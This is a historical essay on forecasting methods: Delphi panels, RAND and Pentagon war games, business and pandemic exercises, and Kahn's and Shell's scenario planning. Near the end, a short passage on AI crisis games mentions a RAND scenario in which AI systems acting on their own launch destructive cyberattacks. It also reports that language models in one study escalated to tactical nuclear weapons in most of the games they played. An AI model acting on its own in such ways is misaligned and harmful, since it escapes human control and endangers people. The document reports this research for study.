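Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, describes the method as a remedy for the faults of committees. The person who talks most tends to sway a committee, and psychologists had found no significant link between influencing a group and knowing the subject. Anonymous answers reduce that person's influence. Committees also spend time on irrelevant or repetitive talk, so the organisers of a Delphi study control what passes between the members. Committee members are also under pressure to compromise. A Delphi group doesn't have to agree, because the organisers report a statistic summarising the answers, usually the median.

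As an invented example, suppose that in 1965 seven experts estimate the year in which a new kind of battery will go on sale.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1970, 1975, 1978, 1980, 1985, 1995, 2020 | 1974, 1976, 1979, 1982, 1985, 1990, 2005 |
| Median (the middle answer) | 1980 | 1982 |
| Interquartile range (roughly the middle half) | 1975 to 1995 | 1976 to 1990 |

After the first round, the organisers send everyone the median and the interquartile range and invite them to revise their answers. They ask the experts outside the range, here the ones who said 1970 and 2020, to give reasons. The first might reply that a laboratory already has a working model, and the second that no known material survives enough charging. The organisers pass on these reasons without names, collect counter-arguments and ask again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg,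 1967) describes four questionnaires in all.

In this example the experts' estimates converge, with the interquartile range shrinking from 20 years to 14. Whether the group's median becomes more accurate depends on when the battery goes on sale. The median's error falls from three years to one if the battery goes on sale in 1983, but grows from one year to three if it goes on sale in 1979.

The rule about reasons also treats the experts unequally. Only those whose estimates fall outside the range have to explain them, and the easiest way to avoid that work is to move into the range. The rule does bring out what dissenters know, which a simple poll would miss. But if the experts in the middle share a mistaken assumption, they may never have to state it.

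### Forecasting the next fifty years

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made the method widely known. Theodore Gordon was a rocket engineer and a consultant to RAND. He and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel replied to each.

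The science panel first listed breakthroughs it considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced these to 49 items, and for each item the panellists assigned probabilities to a series of future periods. From these the organisers worked out the year by which each panellist gave the item a 50% chance of happening. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median year was 1975 and the interquartile range was 1972 to 1988. Gordon and Helmer considered this a reasonable consensus, and found the same for nine other items. They chose 17 of the remaining 39 to take further, at their own discretion.

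Two of the 17 show how hard it is to interpret convergence even with the full record. For chemical control of heredity, the median moved from 1993 to 2000, and the interquartile range narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015. For drugs that control personality, the median moved from 2050 to 2000. But the organisers had reworded both questions between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the clearer wording had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less sure why the medians had moved. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore have come from panellists answering a different question.

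The same vagueness makes the forecasts hard to check. Weather forecasts have improved greatly since 1964, but the item didn't define "reliable". The reworded heredity item asked when chemical control of hereditary defects through molecular engineering would be feasible. Doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial for an inherited disease in 1990, and British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing in 2023. The median forecast of 2000 was ten years too late or 23 years too early, depending on which of these counts. Population is easier to check. The forecast for 2000 was about 5.1 billion people, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

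The panel on war gave a median probability of 10% for another major war within ten years and 25% within 25 years, with escalation the most likely cause. No world war had broken out by 1989, but that outcome is as compatible with a forecast of 5% or 50% as with one of 25%. Judging such probabilities requires many forecasts, so later tournaments score predictions, including those about AI, over many questions.

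Gordon and Helmer said they were mapping possible futures. They did not claim that their predictions were reliable, and they acknowledged that the method could not foresee unexpected breakthroughs. These caveats were reasonable, but they gave medians and quartiles to the year, and a planner who reads "1975" is likely to treat it as a forecast. The best defence of the exercise is probably their own, that governments were already planning decades ahead on somebody's intuition, and it was better to have the intuitions written down and open to criticism.

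### Companies, institutes and Japan

Industry took up the method quickly. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned, most of them company forecasts of technology. TRW, an aerospace and electronics company, ran surveys called Probes in the later 1960s. It asked its own technical staff to estimate when advances that could affect its business would happen, and in the later survey to judge how feasible and desirable each one was. Managers could use the answers to plan research even if the dates were rough, but the company's view of the future then came largely from its own employees.

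Helmer and Gordon left for the Institute for the Future, which they founded with others in 1968. The institute's *Our Future History* notes that opinions in a Delphi study usually converge but sometimes split into two camps. The median can then fall between them, at a value almost nobody believes. By 1975 Linstone and Turoff could fill a handbook with Delphi applications, including a forecast for the plastics industry.

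Japan has used the Delphi method most extensively. Its Science and Technology Agency ran a national survey in 1971, and the government has repeated it about every five years, asking thousands of specialists when particular advances will arrive. About twenty years after the first survey, Japanese officials judged that roughly two-thirds of its topics had at least partly come about. Counting partial successes is a generous standard, and without a comparison, such as the guesses of one well-informed engineer working alone, the figure doesn't show how much the repeated questionnaires added. The surveys may still have been useful because they made specialists in industry, universities and government think about the same list of possibilities.

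The military had paid for Delphi but seemed less keen on it than civilians were. In *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department* (1974), Air Force Major Gerald Eisbernd found little sign of it in the Pentagon, despite its wide civilian use. But he left out classified material to avoid administrative complications, so he could easily have missed some uses. The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971), for example, did not become public until 2010. Dalkey, one of Delphi's inventors, wrote in 1967 that he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used it to support a specific policy decision.

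### Testing groups on questions with known answers

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues began a large set of experiments to test whether the method improved accuracy. They paid students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make a reasoned guess. Estimates for the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

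A group can improve accuracy even without repeated questioning. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and it usually beats more than half when the answers fall on both sides of the truth. Dalkey also found that the average error kept falling as groups grew, up to 29 people, the largest size tested. To show that repeated questioning helps, a Delphi study's final answer therefore has to be more accurate than the first-round median, not just more accurate than a typical individual's answer.

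One experiment compared questionnaires with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered twenty questions, half by each method. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and discussion 7 times. This is weak evidence on its own, since twenty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about one time in four. In another experiment, 23 people answered questions alone, then answered again after seeing the group's median and quartiles. The new median was more accurate on 8 questions, less accurate on 4 and unchanged on 8. After they then talked in small groups, the median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 8.

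The best result for Delphi came from a doctoral student, Robert Campbell, who had graduate students, some with business experience, make short-range forecasts of 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators and the comparison groups on 2. The comparison groups could use any method they liked, so it isn't clear which part of the Delphi procedure helped. When Campbell then brought the Delphi groups together to talk, discussion made their answers worse in seven of nine cases.

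Dalkey concluded that, more often than not, discussion made group estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. His conclusion about discussion seems reasonably well supported for numerical guesses of this kind, but the benefit of feedback is less well supported, mainly because of an earlier experiment he described in 1967. In it, 23 people answered twenty almanac questions and received feedback. A control group of 11 answered the same questions and was then asked to reconsider, without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. On all but two questions the control group converged about as much as the feedback group, and its second answers were just as accurate.

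This suggests that much of the benefit came from having a second try, but feedback also had some effect. In the group that received it, the second interquartile range fell inside the first on every question, while in the control group this happened on only 13 of the 20. Feedback seems to have kept people within the limits they had been shown, which is good only if the true answer lies within them.

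### Accuracy or conformity?

A little algebra helps to separate the two. Suppose that everyone moves the same fraction k of the way towards the median m. A person who first answered x now answers:

x + k(m − x)

The distance between any two answers is multiplied by 1 − k, but the median does not change. If k is one half, the interquartile range in the battery example falls from 20 years to 10 and the group's answer is still 1980. Pure conformity can therefore produce any amount of agreement without affecting the accuracy of the group's estimate. It will usually make the average individual look more accurate, and Dalkey attributed much of the improvement in his students' individual scores to such convergence.

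For the median to improve, people on the wrong side of it must move more than people on the right side. This could happen if those who know less change their answers more readily. Dalkey found that how far people changed their answers depended on their distance from the truth as well as from the median, which is some evidence that they were not just conforming. The effect is modest, and it relies on better-informed people holding out against the group, which the procedure makes tiresome.

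Agreement before any feedback is more informative. Across Dalkey's questions, the correlation between the spread of first-round answers and the group's error was only 0.26, so spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. But when Dalkey averaged over questions with a similar spread, error rose in proportion to spread. First-round spread therefore predicts average error across many questions better than it predicts the error on any one question. This relation doesn't justify confidence in agreement that appears only after people have seen the median.

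Even in the first round, the errors were larger than chance would produce if the answers had been scattered around the truth. The groups shared biases, and adding more people with the same bias doesn't remove it. Real panels may be worse than groups of students. *Group Judgment Technology*, which describes a project Dalkey led for the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, notes that experts tend to nominate other experts who agree with them. A panel recruited this way can start close to consensus without anyone having been persuaded.

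More rounds don't obviously help either. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that most of the narrowing took place between the first and second rounds. In the experiment with ten graduate students, the second-round answers were more accurate than the fourth-round ones. Dalkey could not tell whether the students were tired or had run out of relevant information.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

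The harshest criticism came from inside RAND, in a study funded by the Air Force. In *Delphi Assessment*, the psychologist Harold Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He complained that organisers chose experts unsystematically, asked vague questions, accepted snap judgments on complex issues and steered people towards agreement. In many cases, he wrote, the opinions of experts and laymen were indistinguishable. He also found hardly any serious criticism of the method, although researchers had published hundreds of studies using it. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its validity.

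Sackman was more cautious in criticizing Delphi's results than its method. He had not surveyed all the applications, so he called it "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable. His most damaging criticism was that few studies tied their questions to anything that could later show whether the answers were right. This applies to the 1951 experiment and much of the 1964 study, but less well to Dalkey's almanac experiments, which had right answers but used students and trivia. A later RAND experiment replaced the trivia with short-range predictions, and Delphi did at least as well. That result weakens the objection to almanac questions but doesn't address the objection to using students.

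The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published two replies to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt argued that Sackman had blamed the method for the failings of badly run studies. Joseph Coates thought Sackman was wrong to judge Delphi by the standards for a psychological test, because it was a way of organising deliberation on questions that science could not yet settle.

If Delphi is a structured conversation, as Coates argued, its users should judge it by the arguments and disagreements it reveals and stop quoting the median as if it were a measurement. A company that uses the median date to decide when to build a factory needs the accuracy that Sackman asked about. Goldschmidt's point is fair but limited, because so many people misused Delphi that it needed clearer rules.

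Later reviewers also disagreed. Fred Woudenberg, in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of using judgment, and thought its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform to the reported statistics. Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). In the studies they reviewed, Delphi groups did better than a simple average of individual answers in 12 cases, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five cases, worse in one and about the same in two.

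These counts make a benefit more likely than not, at least on the tasks researchers have tested. They are little help in estimating its size, and the studies varied in procedure. Many were simplified laboratory versions in which students received only medians or averages, without the reasons Helmer had considered so important. The experiments may therefore underrate a well-run study with real experts, or researchers may not have tested the full version enough to know.

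Sackman had the advantage that Delphi was published and had a large open literature. Nobody outside the government could have written such a report on Delphi in the 1950s. Correction was still slow, and the method spread through industry during the twelve years between the abridged report and Sackman's critique. RAND still uses Delphi, and *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) provides a tool for judging the quality of a study, when planning it and after it is finished.

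## War games: from the Pentagon to boardrooms, pandemics and AI

In a war game, people play the sides in a conflict and respond to each other's moves, whereas experts in a Delphi study are kept apart and asked for estimates. Armies had used war games to train officers since the nineteenth century. Germany added politics to some of its games in the early 1930s, and Japan had done the same by the summer of 1941. In the 1950s two divisions of RAND each designed a game about the whole Cold War and disagreed about nearly every part of the design.

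### Two Cold War games at RAND

Olaf Helmer, one of the inventors of Delphi, worked on the first game with other mathematicians in 1954. They wanted fixed rules, so that analysts could replay the game to test a strategy. The players jointly managed nineteen countries with very simple economies. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage each other or go to war, and the rules determined what followed. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the victim of one class of hydrogen bomb attack lost 50% of its capital and 30% of both its population and its military forces. Helmer compared a player to an "analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and produces decisions. Political experts could help write the rules, but he didn't want anyone's intuition to decide the results once play had begun.

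In one session the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied both of them. RAND's social scientists thought the whole design was ridiculous. They thought the game still depended on the mathematicians' judgment, which was now hidden in the numbers they chose. Helmer replied that he had never aimed for detailed realism.

Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues in the social science division then designed a game with hardly any rules. RAND staff played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds took a few days each. Three senior State Department diplomats joined RAND's specialists for the last round, and the players spent nearly all their working time on it for a month.

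### How a free-form game runs

The organisers of such a game, now usually called a free-form game, choose a problem and write a scenario describing the world at the start. They divide the players into teams, each representing a government. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adapted RAND's game there. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) advised having each team write down its goals and expectations before play, so that the players could look back at them later.

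Each team then discusses what its government should do and sends its move in writing to a control group, whose members RAND called referees. Teams can propose any move, but the referees can reject one as implausible, for example if the country doesn't own the weapon it wants to use. If they accept the move, they decide its consequences and how much the other teams learn about it. At RAND, they could leak part of a move or pass on false information. A separate group called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader.

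The control group then moves the clock forward. It may announce that a month has passed, describe what has happened and ask for new moves. An hour of play can represent a week or a month, or the teams can spend days on a single crucial afternoon. RAND set its later games slightly in the future because real news kept interfering with play.

In an invented example, one team sends warships to a coast as a mild warning. The other team, which cannot hear the discussion behind the move, takes it as preparation for an invasion and calls up its reserves. The first team sees the call-up but not the reasoning behind it. In the debriefing, all the teams reveal what they were trying to do, and these two learn what the other meant. Bloomfield reported that almost everyone who had played these games considered the debriefing perhaps the most valuable part.

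Free-form and rule-bound games have roughly opposite weaknesses. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) summarised the complaints that nobody can repeat a free-form game exactly and that players in a rule-bound game usually cannot explore anything its designers left out. A computer can work out the results of a rule-bound game much faster, but it still applies the designers' assumptions. In a free-form game, the equivalent assumptions are in the referees' heads, where they are harder to inspect.

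### Cautious players and lucky forecasts

None of the social scientists' four games ended in nuclear war. W. P. Davison, who was involved, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticised. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that the game's realism engaged the players' emotions and moral sense, while the mathematicians' abstractions made it easy to drop bombs. This is plausible, but the two games also differed in their players, length, rules and purpose. There were also very few games. Even if half of all games of this kind ended in nuclear war, a run of four would avoid it one time in sixteen.

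In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) claimed that political games were useful for education, for finding research problems and for testing a strategy before it was used in reality. Bloomfield thought the case for education was by far the strongest. At MIT he had watched a fiercely anti-American foreign student play the US Secretary of State and come away with grudging respect for the real one.

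Bloomfield was more doubtful about prediction, though he listed some striking successes. Players in RAND's 1956 game anticipated disagreements within NATO over Egypt, and MIT students in 1958 foresaw a revolt by French settlers and soldiers in Algeria that their umpires found hard to believe. These examples are difficult to weigh because he did not count the forecasts that failed. He suggested running several games on the same problem at once, and also giving the problem to an ordinary planning committee and to "one mad genius in a closet". That would have been a good test of whether the game itself added anything.

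### The SIGMA games of 1964

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran ten secret games on Southeast Asia, code-named SIGMA. Two took place in 1964, while President Johnson's advisers were considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the threat of bombing would make North Vietnam's leaders call off the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, because they now had factories to lose.

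According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with two moves and three teams of about 15 people. The Blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. Most of the military players were lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and intelligence officers also sat on the teams. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was there, describes the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. In his account, Blue bombed the North, which took heavy damage but kept increasing its military pressure on the South. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war greatly, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige.

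The players in SIGMA II-64, held in September, were more senior. The *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* proposed a date to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, who agreed to take part. Other players included John McCone, the director of the CIA, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. Henry Rowen, who had helped write RAND's bomber base study, played the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh. Blue's aircraft destroyed every target on the game's original list, yet North Vietnamese soldiers kept arriving in the South. When play stopped, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and attacks on targets in China.

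Accounts differ on who played some of the roles. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, says General Earle Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team, while other accounts put him on the American side. The difference matters a little, because the North Vietnamese team's refusal to give in is more impressive if an American general led it.

Much of the result depended on the control group's judgment that North Vietnam would put up with the bombing, which was the point in dispute. LeMay furiously accused the organisers of the April game of rigging it. The game was also not independent of what intelligence officers already believed. In March an interagency group led by Robert Johnson of the State Department had concluded that bombing would probably not work. The play added a sequence of events in which Blue kept escalating and ended up with worse choices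 than it had started with.

Some later accounts give the players too much credit. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) lists several uncannily accurate predictions, including that US Marines would land at Da Nang on 26 February 1965. They landed on 8 March. But the staff had written the February landing into the scenario before SIGMA II began, so it did not come from a player's move. The staff probably came close because they knew what the Pentagon was planning.

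### Why the games did not change policy

A week after the April game, two CIA officers who had played in it sent McCone a private memorandum complaining that many players had made facile assumptions about what bombing could do and had seriously underestimated the effect of American and world opinion. Ford knew of no reaction to the memorandum. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, did use the game's result. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes him asking the Secretary of State why the government was considering air attacks after a recent war game had shown them to be ineffective.

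Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, to the president. Kempster, relying on Robert Johnson, thought the president had probably read them. Sustained bombing of North Vietnam began on 2 March 1965.

Secrecy can't be the main explanation for this, because several of the president's closest advisers had attended the games. They had other reasons to discount the results. Since March 1964, official policy had held that losing South Vietnam would endanger most of Southeast Asia. The games offered no better way to avoid that loss, and Robert Johnson later admitted that his own group had not found one either. McNamara also thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculation of damage.

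The lesson was also ambiguous, because someone who watches gradual bombing fail can conclude either that the United States should stay out or that it should bomb harder. McCone doubted that the planned air strikes would work, but by late 1964 he believed that any bombing should be sudden and large-scale.

Secrecy mattered more outside the government. In August 1964, between the two games, Congress authorised the president to use force in Southeast Asia by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Most members had no way of knowing that the Pentagon's game in April had ended badly. Knowing might not have changed many votes, but they could have asked about it.

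Goldhamer, Speier and Bloomfield had all described the method publicly by 1959, but the government kept the scenarios, rulings and outcomes secret. Although David Halberstam and Stanley Karnow later wrote about the games in their histories of the war, Robert Johnson could not publish many details of the official work until 1985, and Ford's article stayed secret until 2014. Outsiders need the final reports to separate what the staff wrote in advance from what the players did, as in the case of Da Nang.

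### From war college to boardroom

Business games developed from rule-bound war games. In the mid-1950s RAND built one called Monopologs, in which the player managed the Air Force's stock of spare parts. In 1956 staff of the American Management Association, a training body for executives, visited the Naval War College and decided managers could use something similar. They developed the Top Management Decision Simulation with help from IBM and introduced it in 1957.

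Teams of executives ran competing companies that sold a single product. Each quarter, they set a price and decided how much to spend on production, marketing, research and new plant. An IBM computer calculated each company's sales and profits, which the teams used to plan the next quarter. By 1959, Bloomfield noted, such games had become fairly common in business training, and Harvard, MIT and Carnegie Tech used them in their business schools.

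The executives got quick feedback, which is rare in real management, where a bad investment may take years to show. But they were learning how the programmed market behaved. If the programmers had exaggerated the effect of advertising, for example, the winning team would have learned to spend too much on it. Players who cannot see a computer's formulas are in a similar position to readers without a security clearance, although military secrecy had no part in these games.

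### Dark Winter and Crimson Contagion

Organisers of public health exercises borrowed more from the free-form games. In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partner organisations ran Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president and other former officials played his National Security Council, while working journalists questioned them. The officials faced a smallpox attack on three American cities with only about 12 million doses of vaccine. Two weeks into the scenario, 16,000 people in 25 states had smallpox. The players argued about who should get the vaccine and whether Washington or the states were in charge.

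Nobody played the attackers in Dark Winter, so it lacked the clash between opposing teams that was central to RAND's game. The size of the epidemic also rested on the organisers' assumption that each early case would infect ten other people. Later in 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated 3.5 to 6 in *Transmission Potential of Smallpox in Contemporary Populations*. Over three rounds of infection, a factor of ten multiplies cases by 1,000, and a factor of four by only 64. The death toll depended on this number far more than the arguments over authority did.

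The government later bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Dark Winter may have influenced the decision, but the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 would have been a strong reason to buy it anyway.

In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a much larger exercise in which officials from 19 federal agencies and 12 states responded to an imagined influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble getting supplies. The department's draft report that October was not classified, but officials marked it not for disclosure. The public learned of it when the *New York Times* published it in March 2020, after Covid-19 had begun to spread.

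The scenario writers chose the virus and the number of deaths, so the exercise deserves no credit for their resemblance to Covid-19. The confusion over responsibility is better evidence of the exercise's value, because it arose when real officials tried to do their own jobs. Even so, a few months was very little time to act on the findings.

### AI crisis games

Researchers now use similar games to study crises involving advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes one of the longest-running, Intelligence Rising. Players lead governments and AI companies over several simulated years, deciding how fast to develop the technology and whether to cooperate. Across 43 games, the facilitators often saw destabilizing races and international agreements that players struggled to keep. The findings are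 useful as a list of things to look out for, but fairly weak as measurements because the people who identified these patterns also ran the games.

In 2025 RAND published results from *Infinite Potential*, its own series of exercises in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they faced destructive cyberattacks on the United States without knowing at first whether a foreign state or AI systems acting on their own were responsible. Their choice of response depended heavily on which was responsible. A government could act on that finding without knowing how likely such an attack is, for example by preparing ways to identify the source quickly. Games have also informed written scenarios such as *AI 2027* (2025), which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

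### Possibility and likelihood

RAND researchers were already arguing about what games can prove in the year of the two SIGMA games on bombing. Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones sent each other drafts through RAND's internal mail, as *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts. The three made the exchange public in *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991).

Levine worried that a game follows only one of a huge number of possible paths, and that players may come to believe in that path more than they should. Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, defended games for the surprises they produce. However hard people think, they cannot list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent may do one of those things early in a game. Jones (1985) later took a practical view in *On Free-Form Gaming*, treating the game as an organised way of examining certain problems,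 with limits on its proper use.

Levine and Schelling can both be right, because finding a possibility takes much less evidence than estimating its likelihood. Suppose a misunderstanding arises in 5% of games. It probably won't appear in a single game, but there is a 40% chance that it will appear at least once in ten. Planners who see it can prepare for it, but they still don't know whether it arises in 5% of games or 50%. Real crises, in which the players can die, might also have a different rate from games.

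Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) went further towards measurement by collecting records of 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. Experienced officials and strategists were more reluctant to use them than other players. They mostly argued from deterrence, practicality and reputation, and rarely said that using the weapons would be immoral. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* replies, in effect, that people can act on moral feelings they don't express. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because players who don't mention morality may or may not be acting on it.

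Two cases in 26 is about 8%. Even if the games were independent samples from a larger set, the true rate could reasonably lie between about 1% and 25%. They were not really independent, because the same small circle of organisers designed many of them. Pauly's comparison between kinds of player and his record of their reasons are therefore more informative than the overall rate.

Researchers can partly address this problem by running many short games and changing one thing at a time. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had some groups of national security professionals respond to the loss of a crewed aircraft and others to the loss of a drone. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less severely. Because the rest of the scenario was the same, the difference probably came from the type of aircraft. The experiment is good evidence about how the two responses compare, but not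 about how often real governments retaliate.

AI models can play thousands of war games cheaply, which would solve the problem of having too few games to study if the models behaved like people. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by comparing 214 national security experts with language models in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in particular choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference to its choices.

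Kenneth Payne had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, compared with 8% of Pauly's games. But the models chose from a fixed ladder of actions, as in a rule-bound game, while Pauly's players could propose anything they liked. Researchers would have to put people and current models through the same game to find out how much of the difference comes from the players.

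## Scenarios: from nuclear war planning to Shell

In a war game, the players' moves produce the story. A scenario writer invents the whole story, which is much cheaper, but no opponent can make a move the writer never thought of. Herman Kahn, a physicist who had directed RAND's secret study of civil defence, did more than anyone else to turn scenario writing into a method. He used it to think about nuclear war and then sold it to companies.

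### Reasoning about a war that had never happened

At RAND, Kahn became an expert in Monte Carlo calculations, which estimate a probability by running a model many times with random numbers. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how Kahn came to distrust them as a guide to policy. In 1957 he and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished "statistical uncertainty", which comes from random variation, from "real uncertainty" about people's aims and assumptions. Running a model a million times gives a good estimate of how many bombs will miss, but it won't reveal that the analyst has misjudged what the enemy wants.

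Kahn used scenarios to handle real uncertainty. Each one described an imagined sequence of events in enough detail to show how a situation could come about, step by step, and what each side could do at each step to stop it or help it along. Kahn valued the detail because it made analysts face problems they could otherwise avoid, such as working out who would give the order to escalate a crisis, and why.

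No two countries had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so Kahn relied on assumptions where he had no data. A table in *On Thermonuclear War* listed how long the economy would need to recover for different numbers of American dead: one year after 2 million deaths, ten years after 20 million and a hundred years after 160 million. Kahn wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others, so preparation could be worthwhile. That argument holds even if the numbers are far off, but the same errors could undermine a decision to risk war if it depended on whether recovery took ten years or fifty.

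The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that strategists such as Kahn were passing off political and moral assumptions as science. Kahn's defence was that even a faulty estimate is often better than "a deliberate blank which tends to stop thoughts and research". That is a good reason to write down a guess at the start of a study, but not to give it to a general, who may see a neat table and forget how rough the guess is.

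Another problem with scenarios is that added detail makes them less likely to come true but can make them seem more likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) gives an example from a 1982 conference of professional forecasters. One group put the chance of a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations in the coming year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, although the combination cannot be more likely than the break alone.

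### Selling scenarios to companies

In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute, which at first worked mostly on defence. In 1964 it opened a Futures Program to companies for a fee of $5,000 to $25,000. IBM and Lockheed were among the first year's clients. Members received reports and newsletters and could attend seminars, where Kahn sometimes lectured alone for three days with hundreds of slides. About 100 companies, including General Electric, Mitsubishi and Shell, later paid for a programme on the "corporate environment".

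Kahn offered executives a "standard world", which continued thirteen long-running trends such as population growth and technical progress. He added variations in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disorderly. Companies' own forecasts mostly extended recent figures and gave managers little idea of what to do if those trends changed.

But a company deciding whether to build a factory also needs at least a rough idea of the odds, which scenarios did not provide.

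### One hundred likely innovations

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is one of the few products of this work that anyone can score. They denied trying to predict the future, but listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to rate them. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communications.

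Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

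It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. But Kahn and Wiener seem to have been badly overconfident. They gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, which implies, as Muehlhauser points out, that they put the chances of those on the main list above 83%.

The 80% for computing and communications is also less impressive than it looks, because every item on the list was a forecast that something would arrive. A forecaster who always expects success will score well in a fast-moving field and badly in a slow one, without knowing much about either. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, makes the related point that someone who projected the pace of change in 1966 forward would have expected too much in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics.

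### Shell looks for what is already certain

Shell's planners adapted Kahn's method. In 1965 the company had introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a system that planned the whole business six years ahead, from the oil well to the petrol station. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, writes that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same".

Ted Newland, an executive who had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria, imitated Kahn by calling for a study of the company's prospects up to 2000. According to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), Newland's report suggested that oil-producing countries might nationalise their oil, and that the industry was unlikely to meet expected demand without international tension.

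Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, had also met Kahn. His first scenarios combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios did not help managers decide what to do, because they already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce. In 1971 Wack joined Newland in London. The first scenarios they presented to Shell's top managers had the same fault, and the managers could not see how to use them.

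Wack and his colleagues then tried to separate uncertain events from "predetermined" ones, whose causes had already occurred. Wack's example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which lets anyone foresee floods downstream within days. In the oil market, the planners looked at each exporting country's reserves and how much money it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to fall, so it had reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. No country had both the oil and the motive to pump as much as consumers wanted.

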